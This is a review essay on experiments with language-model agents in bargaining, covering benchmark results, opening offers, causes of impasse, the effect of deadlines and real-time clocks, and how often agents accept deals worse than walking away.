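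Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The surplus shrank with each round, as in Rubinstein's bargaining model. The models agreed in 98.9 per cent of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average. Bargainers who reasoned perfectly about each other's private information would have needed 1.25. Depending on how quickly the surplus shrank, the delay destroyed between 21 and 34 per cent of what the pairs could have gained.

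### What the opening offer does

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a high opening causes a high price, which a comparison of five models that differ in many ways can't show. The paper introduces AgoraBench, a set of nine simulated markets in which language models buy from and sell to each other. Three older Gemini models bought a camera from a seller who opened at either $550 or $520. Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of $444.60 with the higher opening and $432.10 with the lower one. The other two models paid $14.80 and $5.40 more with the higher opening. Raising the opening by $30 therefore raised the final price by between 18 and 49 per cent of that amount.

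Making the first offer helps a buyer only if the bid is low enough. When the buyer opened, the average price Gemini 1.5 Pro paid fell to $422.60, but Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose to $485.60, more than it had paid when either seller opened.

Opening offers also influence negotiations over several issues. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side cared about most. The agents picked this up early and described it accurately in their reasoning, but knowing it did not reliably get them better deals. They often gave the other side what it wanted without asking for something they valued in return, and the final terms reflected the opening offers more than either side's real priorities. An agent could therefore score as flexible on measures of concession and still make poor trades.

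### Thirteen models against the same program

In TERMS-Bench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the partner program has a hidden stance besides its limit and its urgency. The stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. In each round, the program is more likely to accept if the offer is better or the deadline is closer. If it doesn't accept, it usually makes a counteroffer, giving up a share of its remaining room to concede that depends on its urgency, its stance and the agent's own concessions. The language model GPT-5.2 puts these decisions into words but cannot change them.

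The program has six versions, which differ mainly in how strongly they react to the agent's moves and whether their messages reveal their stance. Two of them add random noise or hardball tactics. Each version appears in three situations: an ordinary negotiation, one where the program is under more time pressure, and one where no worthwhile deal exists. With 100 negotiations per combination, each model had 1,800 negotiations, and a worthwhile deal was possible in 1,200 of them.

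These are the results for seven of the 13 models and the three fixed-concession programs. The score in the last column counts a failed negotiation as zero:

| Bargainer | Feasible deals closed | Surplus share in those deals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 0.641 | 0.640 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
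| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Concedes 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Concedes 10% | 94.5% | 0.307 | 0.290 |
| Concedes 1% | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 |

Every language model except GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, closed at least 95 per cent of the feasible deals, so the deal rate is almost no help in telling which of them bargains best. The surplus score does distinguish them. It ranges from 0.52 to 0.69 across those 12 models, which is equivalent to making between about 21 and about 28 of the camera's surplus of 40. Each score is uncertain by about 0.015 either way, so Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 are level, as are GPT-5.5 and several models that the table leaves out. The top and bottom of the range still clearly differ.

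Even the leading models earned less than they could have. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best strategy against their program from its rules, and Claude Opus 4.6 earned 76 per cent of what that strategy earns. In a version of the game with costs and resale values, it made $68,592 over 192 business scenarios, while the best fixed-concession program made $48,776. GPT-4o-mini missed 80 per cent of the available profit. The ranking was similar when the researchers took their prices from 831 real Amazon products, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the 11 models that played both versions, where 1 means an identical order.

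All three fixed programs beat GPT-4o-mini and lost to every other language model, but they are weaker opponents than they seem. The 1 per cent program hardly moves its own price, yet it got only 30 per cent of the surplus in its deals. This can happen only if it opened close to its own limit or accepted offers close to that limit. It conceded slowly but was not firm in its opening demand or in the offers it accepted, so its result does not show that a consistently firm program would lose.

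The opponent in TERMS-Bench may leave only after a grace period, and only if the agent's current offer is beyond the opponent's reservation value. An agent that demands nearly the whole surplus can therefore lose the deal only by running out of rounds, as long as its offers stay inside the zone of possible agreement. A human seller might well walk away from such a buyer, so TERMS-Bench probably understates the risk of bargaining firmly.

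Zhang and colleagues also ran each negotiation only once per model, with the randomness in the model's answers set to the minimum. The averages over 1,200 negotiations are reliable, but they don't show how much a model's price would vary if it repeated the same negotiation, which someone selling one house would want to know.

### Rigid schedules and unstable offers

Language models are much less tolerant opponents than the TERMS-Bench program. In AgoraBench, Oh and colleagues had a formula set the buyer's price, raising it in equal steps from 50 to 100 per cent of the budget, while the language model only wrote the messages. They tested six buyer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, against DeepSeek-V3.2 as the seller. The buyers closed 96.4 per cent of single-product negotiations when they chose their own prices, but only 36.2 per cent when the formula did. According to Oh and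 colleagues, the seller left before the price had risen far enough.

The weakness of a formula that raises its bid every round is that it ignores the seller. It is not a hard bargainer in the end, because its bid eventually reaches the whole budget. The same prices also produced very different results depending on which model wrote the messages. Gemini 3 Flash closed 76.7 per cent of its deals, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B closed 4.9 per cent. Those differences must come from the wording or from decisions the formula left to the model, so measures based only on prices would miss them.

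Some models have the opposite problem and cannot keep to a price. Oh and colleagues show a negotiation in which GPT-4o-mini, as the buyer, offered $480, then lowered its bid to $475 and $450, though the seller had done nothing to justify the cuts, and later went back to $480 before agreeing. They describe this as a habit mainly of smaller models, but they illustrate it with a transcript and do not count how often it happens. TERMS-Bench cannot detect the habit because it forbids backward offers, so a model that has it may look steadier there than it would in an open conversation.

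### People and language models

In the house sale that Shah and colleagues studied, any price from $225,000 to $235,000 was acceptable to both sides. The human negotiations came from an earlier experiment by Heddaya and colleagues. Four small OpenAI models played the same roles in self-play, 100 times each. People settled at a median of $230,000, the midpoint of the range. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000, the lowest price the seller would accept. The median was $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. Removing the conversation and leaving only the numbers changed these medians by at most $500.

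Shah and colleagues then described one or both sides as strong or weak. A weak seller, for instance, had to sell in a recession, while a strong buyer had other houses to choose from and no hurry. When GPT-4o-mini also had details of the house, it settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios. GPT-4.1-nano settled between $233,800 and $235,000 in all six, so weak sellers did about as well as strong ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models bargain towards a fixed point whatever their position.

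The prompts may account for part of this. In the scenarios with unequal power, the buyer's prompt set a target price of $225,000, exactly the seller's limit, so a buyer that moves toward that price may simply be following its prompt. The scenarios also left both limits unchanged, so a buyer with "several options" could still pay up to $235,000. The seller's hurry is better evidence, because it should have lowered the price even with the same limits, and for most of these models it did not do so consistently.

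Shah and colleagues also write that negotiating ability does not improve with better models. Their evidence, from four small models made by one company, is too narrow to support that. Self-play also cannot rank models, since a model that improves equally as buyer and seller gets the same price as before. Later cross-play and scripted experiments contradict the general claim. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models, came last in TERMS-Bench, with less than 40 per cent of the next-lowest model's score.

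Among models above a certain level of competence, the division of the surplus seems to depend more on how a model has learned to behave than on how capable it is. In TERMS-Bench, Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that is small compared with the leading commercial systems, beat GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 beat its successor, Opus 4.7, by 0.694 to 0.660. Liang and Xu found that a model's developer predicted who would gain at whose expense better than its general capability rank did. They also found that an instruction about how patiently to bargain affected the division of the surplus more than any other factor they varied, so the default behaviour can be changed.

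People and models can also reach similar totals while bargaining differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, for real money. Every player valued a green chip at $0.50 and had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Players took turns proposing swaps, nine per game. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to separate groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and purpose-built programs. The programs kept a running estimate of how much the other players valued their chips and proposed the swap with the highest expected profit.

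In the version with three colours, the human players achieved 59 per cent of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o 62 per cent. Across the versions, the purpose-built programs achieved 74 to 80 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42 to 45 per cent. Although GPT-4o's total gain was similar to that of the human players, the language models bargained differently. People mostly proposed to swap equal numbers of chips, while the language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have left them worse off. The other language models usually accepted. The purpose-built programs asked for more than they gave, and the others often turned them down.

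The group's total gain doesn't reflect this kind of generosity. Suppose one player values blue chips at $0.90, another values them at $0.20, and both value green chips at $0.50. If the first gives one green chip for one blue, it gains $0.40 and the other gains $0.30. If it gives two green chips, it loses $0.10 and the other gains $0.80. The group gains $0.70 either way. When all the agents are equally generous, their individual gains and losses also tend to even out, so none of them appears to be a soft bargainer. Against the purpose-built programs, the same habit would probably have lost the language models money, but Qian and colleagues never tested them in mixed groups. Both language models date from 2024, so the finding is better evidence of how totals can mislead than of how newer models trade.

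### Language models in a crowded market

One-to-one bargaining leaves out competition, so it misses one of the main risks of being firm. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues simulated a freight market with nine negotiating programs representing shippers and carriers. Each shipper bargained with every carrier at the same time, for up to 12 turns. A matching procedure then paired shippers with carriers, and shippers preferred the cheapest carrier that had agreed a price with them. A carrier could negotiate a high rate and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

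Four of the carriers show the trade-off. The margin is the agreed rate minus the route's reference price, averaged over all days, with zero for a day without a job:

| Carrier program | Days with a job, balanced market | Margin | Days with a job, few shippers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 93% | −$46 | 94% | −$62 |
| Optimiser | 79% | $80 | 76% | $75 |
| Imitation learner | 79% | $99 | 62% | $65 |
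| Reinforcement learner | 62% | $90 | 16% | $41 |

The fixed-rule carrier nearly always found work, at rates below the reference price. The reinforcement learner had trained by trial and error in isolated negotiations, where no rival could undercut it. It did well in the balanced market. When shippers were scarce, it still earned about $255 per job but found work on only 16 per cent of days. The optimiser, which estimated what the other side would accept and set its offers accordingly, earned about $99 per job but more overall. A one-to-one tournament would not have revealed the reinforcement learner's weakness.

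De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also entered nine language models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), against three of the programs. In 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs, the language models lost 32 by a statistically significant margin and won none. The mid-sized models were the most accommodating as carriers. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B found a job every day, but at an average of $113 and $136 below the reference price, respectively. On a route of average price, the lowest rate a carrier was allowed to accept is about $143 below the reference price, so Qwen conceded nearly as much as it could. Gemini 2.5 Flash's quick concessions had not won it more deals in the one-to-one tournament. Here quick concessions did win jobs, because the matching procedure rewards the lowest price, but those jobs were worth little to the carriers.

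The best language model, Llama 3.3 70B, did much better. As a carrier it earned $25 above the reference price, compared with $64 and $69 for the two strong programs. As a shipper it had the highest average profit of all 12 participants, though the lead was too small to rule out chance. All nine language models were open-weight models running on a single workstation, and none was near the frontier in November 2026. The results show that purpose-built programs can beat cheap language models at haggling, but they don't show whether those programs would beat the best models. All the prices are synthetic. The researchers work for a company that develops automated freight negotiation.

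DeepSeek-R1 70B got a job on only 2.5 per cent of days, in either role, because it answered too slowly. The workstation's graphics card could not hold the whole model, so each answer took about 92 seconds, and the experiment cut off any answer after 90. The low rate could be mistaken for extreme rigidity, although the model was not holding out for a better price.

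## When does a negotiation without a deal show rigidity, and when only the deadline?

DeepSeek-R1 missed freight jobs because of a slow computer, though the failures looked like stubbornness. Other failed negotiations are just as easy to misread. An impasse has at least five possible causes, and only one is rigidity, in which both parties hold out when each could still gain by compromising.

### Five ways to end without a sale

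As before, the camera's seller has a limit of 100 and the buyer one of 140, unless the table gives another.

| Cause | What happens | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| No deal was possible | The buyer can pay at most 90 | The two limits do not overlap |
| Rational walk-away | The buyer stops at 95, so the seller goes to the dealer | The party that left had no offer better than its outside option |
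| Mutual holding out | The seller repeats 125 and the buyer repeats 118 | Each could accept the other's offer at a profit, and neither moves |
| Protocol error | The seller writes "agreed at 120" but leaves the acceptance field empty | The words and the recorded action disagree, or an answer is invalid or late |
| Running out of time or turns | The seller asks 130, the buyer bids 115, and each is moving by 5 a round when the limit arrives | The gap was still closing |

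To tell why a negotiation failed, researchers need both parties' limits, the last offer each received, a record of who ended the negotiation, and a check that every answer was valid. When one party walks away, the other may be the rigid one. For example, if a buyer with a limit of 140 offers no more than 95, a seller whose limit is above 95 is sensible to refuse, while the buyer may be rigid or bluffing. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that some worthwhile deals must fail when both sides hide their limits.

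Negotiations often fail because at least one side wants them to. In *Negotiation Impasses*, Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022) surveyed people about their most recent negotiations, and 29 per cent had ended without agreement. Both sides had wanted the impasse in 17 per cent of these failures, one side had forced it on the other in 39 per cent, and neither had wanted it in 44 per cent. These figures rest on one party's account of what both sides wanted, but they support the review's main argument that overlap between the two sides' limits doesn't mean both want a deal. People may refuse a deal to protect their reputation, but in most AI experiments there are no future partners and the payoff is a fixed number of points, so an agent that refuses a profitable deal usually doesn't have that reason.

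The exercises that researchers use also affect how often people fail to agree. Schweinsberg and colleagues searched the text of more than 175 teaching exercises and found 3,055 words about agreement but only 232 about impasse, even though their search included more impasse words. The exercises also tend to have a wide zone of possible agreement. Backus and others studied 25 million eBay negotiations, in which nobody steered the parties towards a deal, and found that 55 per cent ended in impasse. The impasse rate in a classroom exercise is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a real market, whether people or AI agents are bargaining.

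Ending a negotiation without a deal is correct when no deal was possible. TERMS-Bench includes 600 such negotiations per model, and nearly every model avoided a false agreement in all of them. However, an agent can do this without noticing that the limits don't overlap, by making offers until the rounds run out. Zhang and colleagues therefore count separately how often the agent recognises that no deal is possible and rejects, and the models differed widely on that measure.

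### The same agents with a different cap

Suppose two agents have a 0.2 chance of agreeing in each round. The chance that they still have no deal after *n* rounds is 0.8ⁿ, so 33 per cent of negotiations end in an impasse with a cap of 5 rounds, 11 per cent with a cap of 10, and 1 per cent with a cap of 20. Two research teams could test identical agents with different caps and report impasse rates of 33 and 1 per cent, and a reader who saw only those rates would think one team's agents were much more stubborn.

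Statisticians call an observation censored when it stops before the event of interest has happened. A pair that reaches a 5-round cap without a deal is censored, because we know only that a deal would have taken more than 5 rounds. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They calculate the risk of death per year among the patients still under observation, rather than recording the survivors as never dying.

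The equivalent for bargaining is the number of deals divided by the total number of rounds the pairs played. If 100 pairs bargain under a 5-round cap, about 67 reach a deal. All 100 pairs play the first round, 80 play the second, then 64, 51 and 41, which makes 336 rounds. The estimate is 67/336, or 0.20 per round. Under a 10-round cap, the pairs make 89 deals in 446 rounds, which is again 0.20. The impasse rate is three times as high under the 5-round cap, but the chance of agreement per round is the same.

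When one party walks away, the negotiation is over, so assuming that the pair would have agreed later would overstate how agreeable the agents are. Researchers can instead report the chance of agreement and the chance of a walk-away for each round, and treat only the pairs still bargaining at the cap as censored.

They should also check whether the chance of agreement stays constant. Suppose half of the pairs have a 0.4 chance of agreeing in each round and the other half never agree. In the first round, 20 per cent of the pairs reach a deal, as before. But the pairs that can agree soon do so and drop out, and the chance among the rest falls to 15 per cent in the second round and 5 per cent in the fifth. The impasse rate is 54 per cent with a cap of 5 rounds and still 50 per cent with a cap of 20. The extra rounds add few deals, so these impasses are better evidence of rigidity than those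 in the first example.

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), language models played the parties to legal disputes, and the researchers varied the number of bargaining turns on a sample of 100 cases. More turns raised the success rate only slightly. Bargaining style mattered much more, and parties with a competitive style had a significantly lower success rate. The turn limit therefore probably did not cause most of the failures.

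### Why a known deadline changes the bargaining

A cap can change how agents bargain as well as censor the outcome, because a party that knows when the negotiation ends can plan for the end. If the camera's seller makes the last offer and asks 139, the buyer is better off by 1 paying it than going without a deal. A seller or buyer who expects to make the last offer therefore has a reason to refuse every earlier one.

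*Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) reports an experiment with people playing a game in which a deadline reverses the theoretical result. A proposer offered a responder some of 25 tokens worth five cents each. If the responder rejected the offer, the proposer had to raise it or end the game with nothing for either player. Without a deadline, a purely self-interested proposer would always rather raise the offer than end with nothing, so the responder can hold out for 24 tokens. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer 1 token.

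The players moved in the predicted direction, but much less than predicted. The average accepted offer was 13.3 tokens without a deadline, 11.5 with a three-minute deadline and 10.5 with a one-minute deadline. The share of games that ended without a deal rose from 13 per cent without a deadline to 20 per cent with three minutes and 22 per cent with one minute, the last two calculated from the counts of agreements. The failures without a deadline can't be due to a lack of time. In 25 of the 128 cases where a player rejected an offer of 13 tokens, slightly more than half, the proposer ended the game, although an offer of 14 would have left the proposer 11 tokens if the other player accepted it.

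If a negotiation has a 10 per cent chance of breaking off after every round, nobody can wait for the final offer, because nobody knows which one it will be. For parties who care only about their average gain, that risk has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9 in Rubinstein's model, so they should split the surplus almost evenly.

Sometimes only one party knows the deadline. In the experiment in *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, negotiators did better when they revealed their deadline, whether their outside option was strong or weak. This contradicts the common advice to hide a deadline to avoid looking weak. Revealing it probably helps because a deadline ends the negotiation for both sides. If the camera's seller has to leave in five minutes and the buyer doesn't know it, the seller hurries while the buyer takes its time.

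Delay can also cost money. Suppose the surplus shrinks by 10 per cent after each round, and the parties alternate offers up to a known final round. In theory the first proposer gets the whole surplus if there is one round, 10 per cent if there are two, and 91 per cent if there are three, because the advantage goes to whoever makes the last offer. But *Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments* (Heggedal and McKay, 2024) compared three ways of making delay costly and found that the number of rounds didn't affect how people bargained under any of them. The evidence on whether people responded to the size of the cost was mixed. Researchers therefore can't rely on the theory to predict how much an agent's offers will change with more rounds or more time, and have to measure it.

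### How people respond to deadlines

People tend to agree at the last moment, a pattern that Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker named the deadline effect in a 1988 article on bargaining experiments. Gneezy and colleagues, including Roth, write that this bunching of agreements near the end varies far less with the bargaining situation than other features of the outcome do. They also cite a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70 per cent settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 per cent on the day of the trial. Because people's chance of agreeing in a given round rises sharply as the deadline approaches, an experimenter who stopped a ten-round negotiation after the eighth round without warning would record many impasses that the last two rounds would have prevented.

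Experiments differ on whether less time means fewer deals. Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998), in *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, combined the results of many studies and found that high time pressure made people concede more, cooperate more and reach agreement more often. The effect on their strategy was stronger when the deadline was near and when the negotiation was simple, and weaker when the other side was inflexible and used tough tactics. But Schweinsberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Ghosh in which showing negotiators each offer after a 45-second delay, instead of immediately, raised the impasse rate from 14 to 46 per cent.

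These results are compatible because a tight deadline makes people more willing to concede at any given moment but leaves them less time to do so. Which effect is larger depends on how much time the parties need just to exchange offers.

*Concession Bargaining* separates the two effects. In this experiment 288 people divided 650 points in pairs. If they failed to agree, one player got 175 points and the other 25. The players stated their demands simultaneously, and could lower them in later attempts but never raise them. If neither player lowered a demand, the game ended at once. Some games allowed up to three attempts and others up to five:

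| Outcome | Up to 3 attempts | Up to 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 91.0% | 80.9% |
| Neither player conceded | 3.8% | 17.7% |
| Ran out of attempts | 5.2% | 1.4% |

With more attempts, fewer pairs ran out of attempts, as the censoring calculation would suggest. But failures from mutual refusal rose more than fourfold, and the total impasse rate doubled. Some increase was likely because both players had more occasions to refuse. But with five attempts, the odds that a player would refuse to concede on each occasion were also about twice as high, and players made smaller concessions. A longer horizon made people bargain harder, so researchers can't assume that adding rounds leaves agents' firmness unchanged.

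People who bargain for others may respond differently to time pressure. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* describes a laboratory game in which time pressure made people less competitive when they negotiated only for themselves, but not when they had to answer to constituents. AI agents nearly always bargain for a principal, so results for human representatives may be the closest to their situation.

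### Agents that lose track of the clock

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested how language models bargain against a real clock. Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate and negotiated over salary, start date, holiday and four other issues. Each side had a private table of the points it would earn for every option, and an outside option worth 4,500 points if they reached no deal. The sides valued some issues differently, so both could gain by trading. One possible contract, for example, was worth 9,600 points to the manager and 14,200 to the candidate, so an impasse left each side with less than half the points it could have earned.

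In the main experiment, both sides were GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and they had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. In one condition, the prompt stated the time limit once, at the start. In the other, every message from the other side also included the time remaining, such as "137 seconds left". Sehgal and colleagues ran 100 negotiations for each combination of time limit and condition.

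| Time limit | Deals when the limit was stated once | Deals when agents saw the time left |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All | 4% (12 of 300) | 32% (97 of 300) |

Seeing the time left hardly changed the agents' offers. With or without it, the first offers were worth about 20,000 points to the two sides combined, and the last ones about 19,500. But an offer of the same value to its recipient, under the same time limit, had about six times the odds of acceptance when the agents saw the time left.

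These agents would probably score as extremely rigid on any measure based on deal rates. But when Sehgal and colleagues replaced the clock with a limit of five to nine messages, the same model closed 98 to 100 per cent of its deals. The five negotiations that failed did so because one side deliberately took its outside option, not because the messages ran out. Taking that option is rational if the last offer was worth less than 4,500 points and a mistake otherwise. The agents with a clock they couldn't see had exchanged 6.7 messages on average, while five were enough for nearly every pair with a message limit. So they had enough messages to reach a deal, and the model could negotiate one.

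The contrast is clearer in the chance of agreement per message, which was 0.6 per cent when the agents were told the time limit once and 4.5 per cent when they saw the time left. With a limit of five messages it was about 20 per cent or more, since the agents made 99 deals in at most 500 messages. Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't perfect. Under a message limit, agents don't need to estimate elapsed time, but they can also write long messages without using up their time, so the limit changes the negotiation as well as the unit of measurement.

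The 68 per cent of negotiations that failed although the agents saw the time left are harder to classify. The agents could have reached a deal worth having but kept making counteroffers as time ran out, which fits the definition of rigidity as a failure to respond to the time left. But they may also have misjudged how long a message takes. The experiment simulated speech by counting each message against the clock at 150 words per minute. At that rate an average message of about 90 words takes about 36 seconds, so an agent that makes a counteroffer with 40 seconds left leaves its partner almost no time to accept.

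Sehgal and colleagues repeated the experiment without the simulated speech delay and with shorter time limits:

| Time limit, no speech delay | Limit stated once | Time left shown |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0% | 3% |
| 30 seconds | 1% | 84% |
| 60 seconds | 83% | 96% |
| 120 seconds or more | close to 100% | close to 100% |

The speech delay therefore does not explain why the time display helps. The table also shows that an impasse rate means little without the time limit. When the limit is stated once, the same model fails to reach a deal in 99 per cent of negotiations at 30 seconds and in 17 per cent at 60 seconds.

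In another condition, every message carried the reminder "Deadline approaching--act with urgency" but did not give the time left. This raised the deal rate even more than the countdown did. The reminder was the same from the first reply to the last, so the agents could not tell from it how much time remained. It seems to have made them more willing to settle, whereas the countdown only gave them a reason to settle. An agent that responds to the words alone may also respond to a partner who invents a deadline, which Sehgal and colleagues did not test.

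A second hiring case, with eight issues and a different point structure, gave a much weaker result. The agents closed no deals at any time limit when they were told the limit only once, and closed deals in at most 5 per cent of negotiations when they saw the time left, even with eight minutes. With rates so close to zero, it is hard to tell whether the effect carries over to other negotiations.

### Long messages, slow thinking and different models

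Other models differed greatly in the same hiring case. Some of them also had a setting for reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table covers nine of the ten configurations, and the message counts and lengths are from the condition in which the agents heard the limit once:

| Model | Messages per negotiation | Words per message | Deals, limit stated once | Deals, time left shown |
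|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 106 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 7.7 | 48 | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.8 | 99 | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 6.7 | 93 | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 | 141 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.7 | 216 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 3.3 | 153 | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 1.9 | 49 | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 2.9 | 208 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

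Only five of the ten differences between the two conditions are statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The models that did worst under the time limit exchanged few messages. GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B with reasoning spent so much time thinking that they managed about two messages per negotiation. Sehgal and colleagues say the results can't show whether these two models were aware of the time.

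For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they suggest that a lack of negotiating skill may be the main problem. Its long messages are another possible cause. Without reasoning, it used 208 words per message, which take 83 seconds to speak, so two such agents can exchange only about three messages in four minutes. GPT-5.1 wrote messages of similar length and did almost as badly. The test with message limits used only GPT-5.1-chat-latest, so it doesn't show whether Claude would have closed deals if long messages hadn't used up its time.

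The deal rate can also make a weak negotiator look accommodating and sensible. Qwen3-8B without reasoning had the second-highest deal rate when the agents were told the limit once. But its last offers were worth on average only about 9,100 points to the two sides combined, barely more than the 9,000 they would have had by walking away.

In May 2026, several months after the first experiments, Sehgal and colleagues tried two more ways of helping the agents. One repeated the original time limit at every turn. The other told the agents to count the words so far, divide by 2.5 words per second and subtract the result from the limit before choosing a move. Each ran in its own batch with fresh comparison groups. These are the changes in the deal rate, in percentage points, compared with stating the limit once:

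| Model | Limit repeated | Time left shown, same batch | Told to track time | Time left shown, same batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7.3 | +28.0 | +12.4 | +27.0 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4.4 | +20.7 | +34.0 | +22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | −2.7 | +9.0 | −2.0 | +19.0 |

Repeating the limit helped two of the models a little, so forgetting the deadline explains at most a small part of the failures. Telling the agents to track time helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than showing them the time, so this model could work out roughly how much time was left but didn't do so unless told. The same instruction had no effect on GPT-5-mini with the speech delay. Without the delay, GPT-5-mini closed 95 to 98 per cent of its deals when the prompt only stated the limit, but 21 to 60 per cent when the prompt also told it to track time. The prescribed calculation includes only spoken words, although the time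 a model takes to write its answer also counts towards the limit.

Sehgal and colleagues conclude only that adaptation to real deadlines depends on the model and on how the prompt presents the time. They can't explain why the same help works for one model and harms another. They tested no people, so it is unknown whether people who heard the limit only once would have done better. They also tested only short negotiations between two agents, with few prompt wordings. OpenAI can change the model behind the name GPT-5.1-chat-latest at any time, and its deal rate with the time left shown was 32 per cent in the first experiments and 23 to 24 per cent in May. Sehgal and colleagues therefore compare results only within a batch.

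### Designing the test so that the deadline shows

As the simplest safeguard, researchers can randomly assign each pair of agents a cap of 5, 10 or 20 rounds, tell both agents the cap, and compare the first four rounds across the three groups. If the chance of agreement per round is the same in all three, the cap only cuts the bargaining short, and a single per-round agreement rate describes the agents. If the agents concede faster under the short cap, they are adjusting to the time available. An agent that makes the same offers in round 4 of 5 as in round 4 of 20 is ignoring the deadline, which is one form of rigidity. To study bargaining without a known final round, researchers can instead end each negotiation with a fixed probability per round and tell the agents that probability.

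They should also state the time left at every turn, in the same unit that ends the negotiation. If the limit is in seconds, the agents need to know how many seconds a message takes. A study of whether agents can track time has to withhold this information from some of them. Those agents' deal rates then depend on timekeeping as well as firmness, so the study also needs a comparison group that sees the time left or has a limit in turns.

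Researchers should separately report feasible impasses, where a deal was possible but not reached, and sort them by cause. Suppose a deal is impossible in 30 of 100 negotiations, and 28 of those correctly end without one. Of the other 70, 12 also end without a deal: 5 run out of rounds while the gap is closing, 2 end in a rational walk-away, 1 ends with an invalid answer and 4 end with both sides refusing to move. The overall impasse rate is 40 per cent, and the feasible impasse rate is 17 per cent. Rigidity causes the impasse in 4 of the 70, or about 6 per cent.

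## How often do agents accept deals worse than walking away?

An agent can also fail by accepting a deal that leaves its principal worse off than no deal, as when the camera's seller has a limit of 100 but sells for 95. Such a deal violates what economists call individual rationality. Researchers usually report a violation rate, the share of negotiations in which an agent accepts a price worse than its limit.

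How firmly an agent bargains does not determine how often it accepts a deal worse than walking away. In TERMS-Bench, one program concedes quickly, giving up 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. Its price approaches the limit without reaching it, and the program never crossed its limit in 1,800 negotiations. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern among language models. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro compromised quickly when a deal was possible but kept to its limit when none was. GLM-5.1 opened with strong demands but sometimes went past its limit when no deal was possible.

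### Where the limit comes from

In most experiments, researchers write each agent's limit into the prompt. Bergemann and colleagues gave each agent a maximum or minimum price, forbade any deal beyond it, and told it to follow a checking procedure before every decision. A program can then detect violations by comparing the agreed price with the limit.

A real principal may never state the lowest price they would accept. For example, a camera's owner might write, "I'd like about 130, and a dealer offered me 100 last month." The agent has to judge whether the dealer's offer still stands, what the trip to the dealer would cost the owner, and how soon the owner wants the money. If the offer stands and the trip costs 8, the limit is 92 and a sale at 95 is fine. If the dealer would now pay 110, the same sale is a mistake. Careful researchers could disagree about whether the agent should have accepted,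 so there is no clean violation rate for limits of this kind. Asking the owner afterwards may not settle the question, since the employees in Project Deal did not notice when they had the weaker agent.

In some experiments, the researchers tell the agent its costs and the value of the goods, and the agent has to calculate its limit. There is still a right answer, but some models get it wrong far more often than when the prompt states the limit.

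### Violations depend on the opponent

*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson and others, 2024), one of two early studies cited by Bergemann and colleagues, found that models often accepted offers worse than an available alternative, and did not pursue consistent goals. The other, by Xia and others (2024), counted violations of bargaining rationality and found that hostile tactics could push models into irrational concessions.

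The five models in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament did much better. When a worthwhile deal existed, each model accepted a price beyond its limit in less than 1 per cent of negotiations, and the differences between models were too small to be meaningful. The rates did not rise or fall with the price of the goods either.

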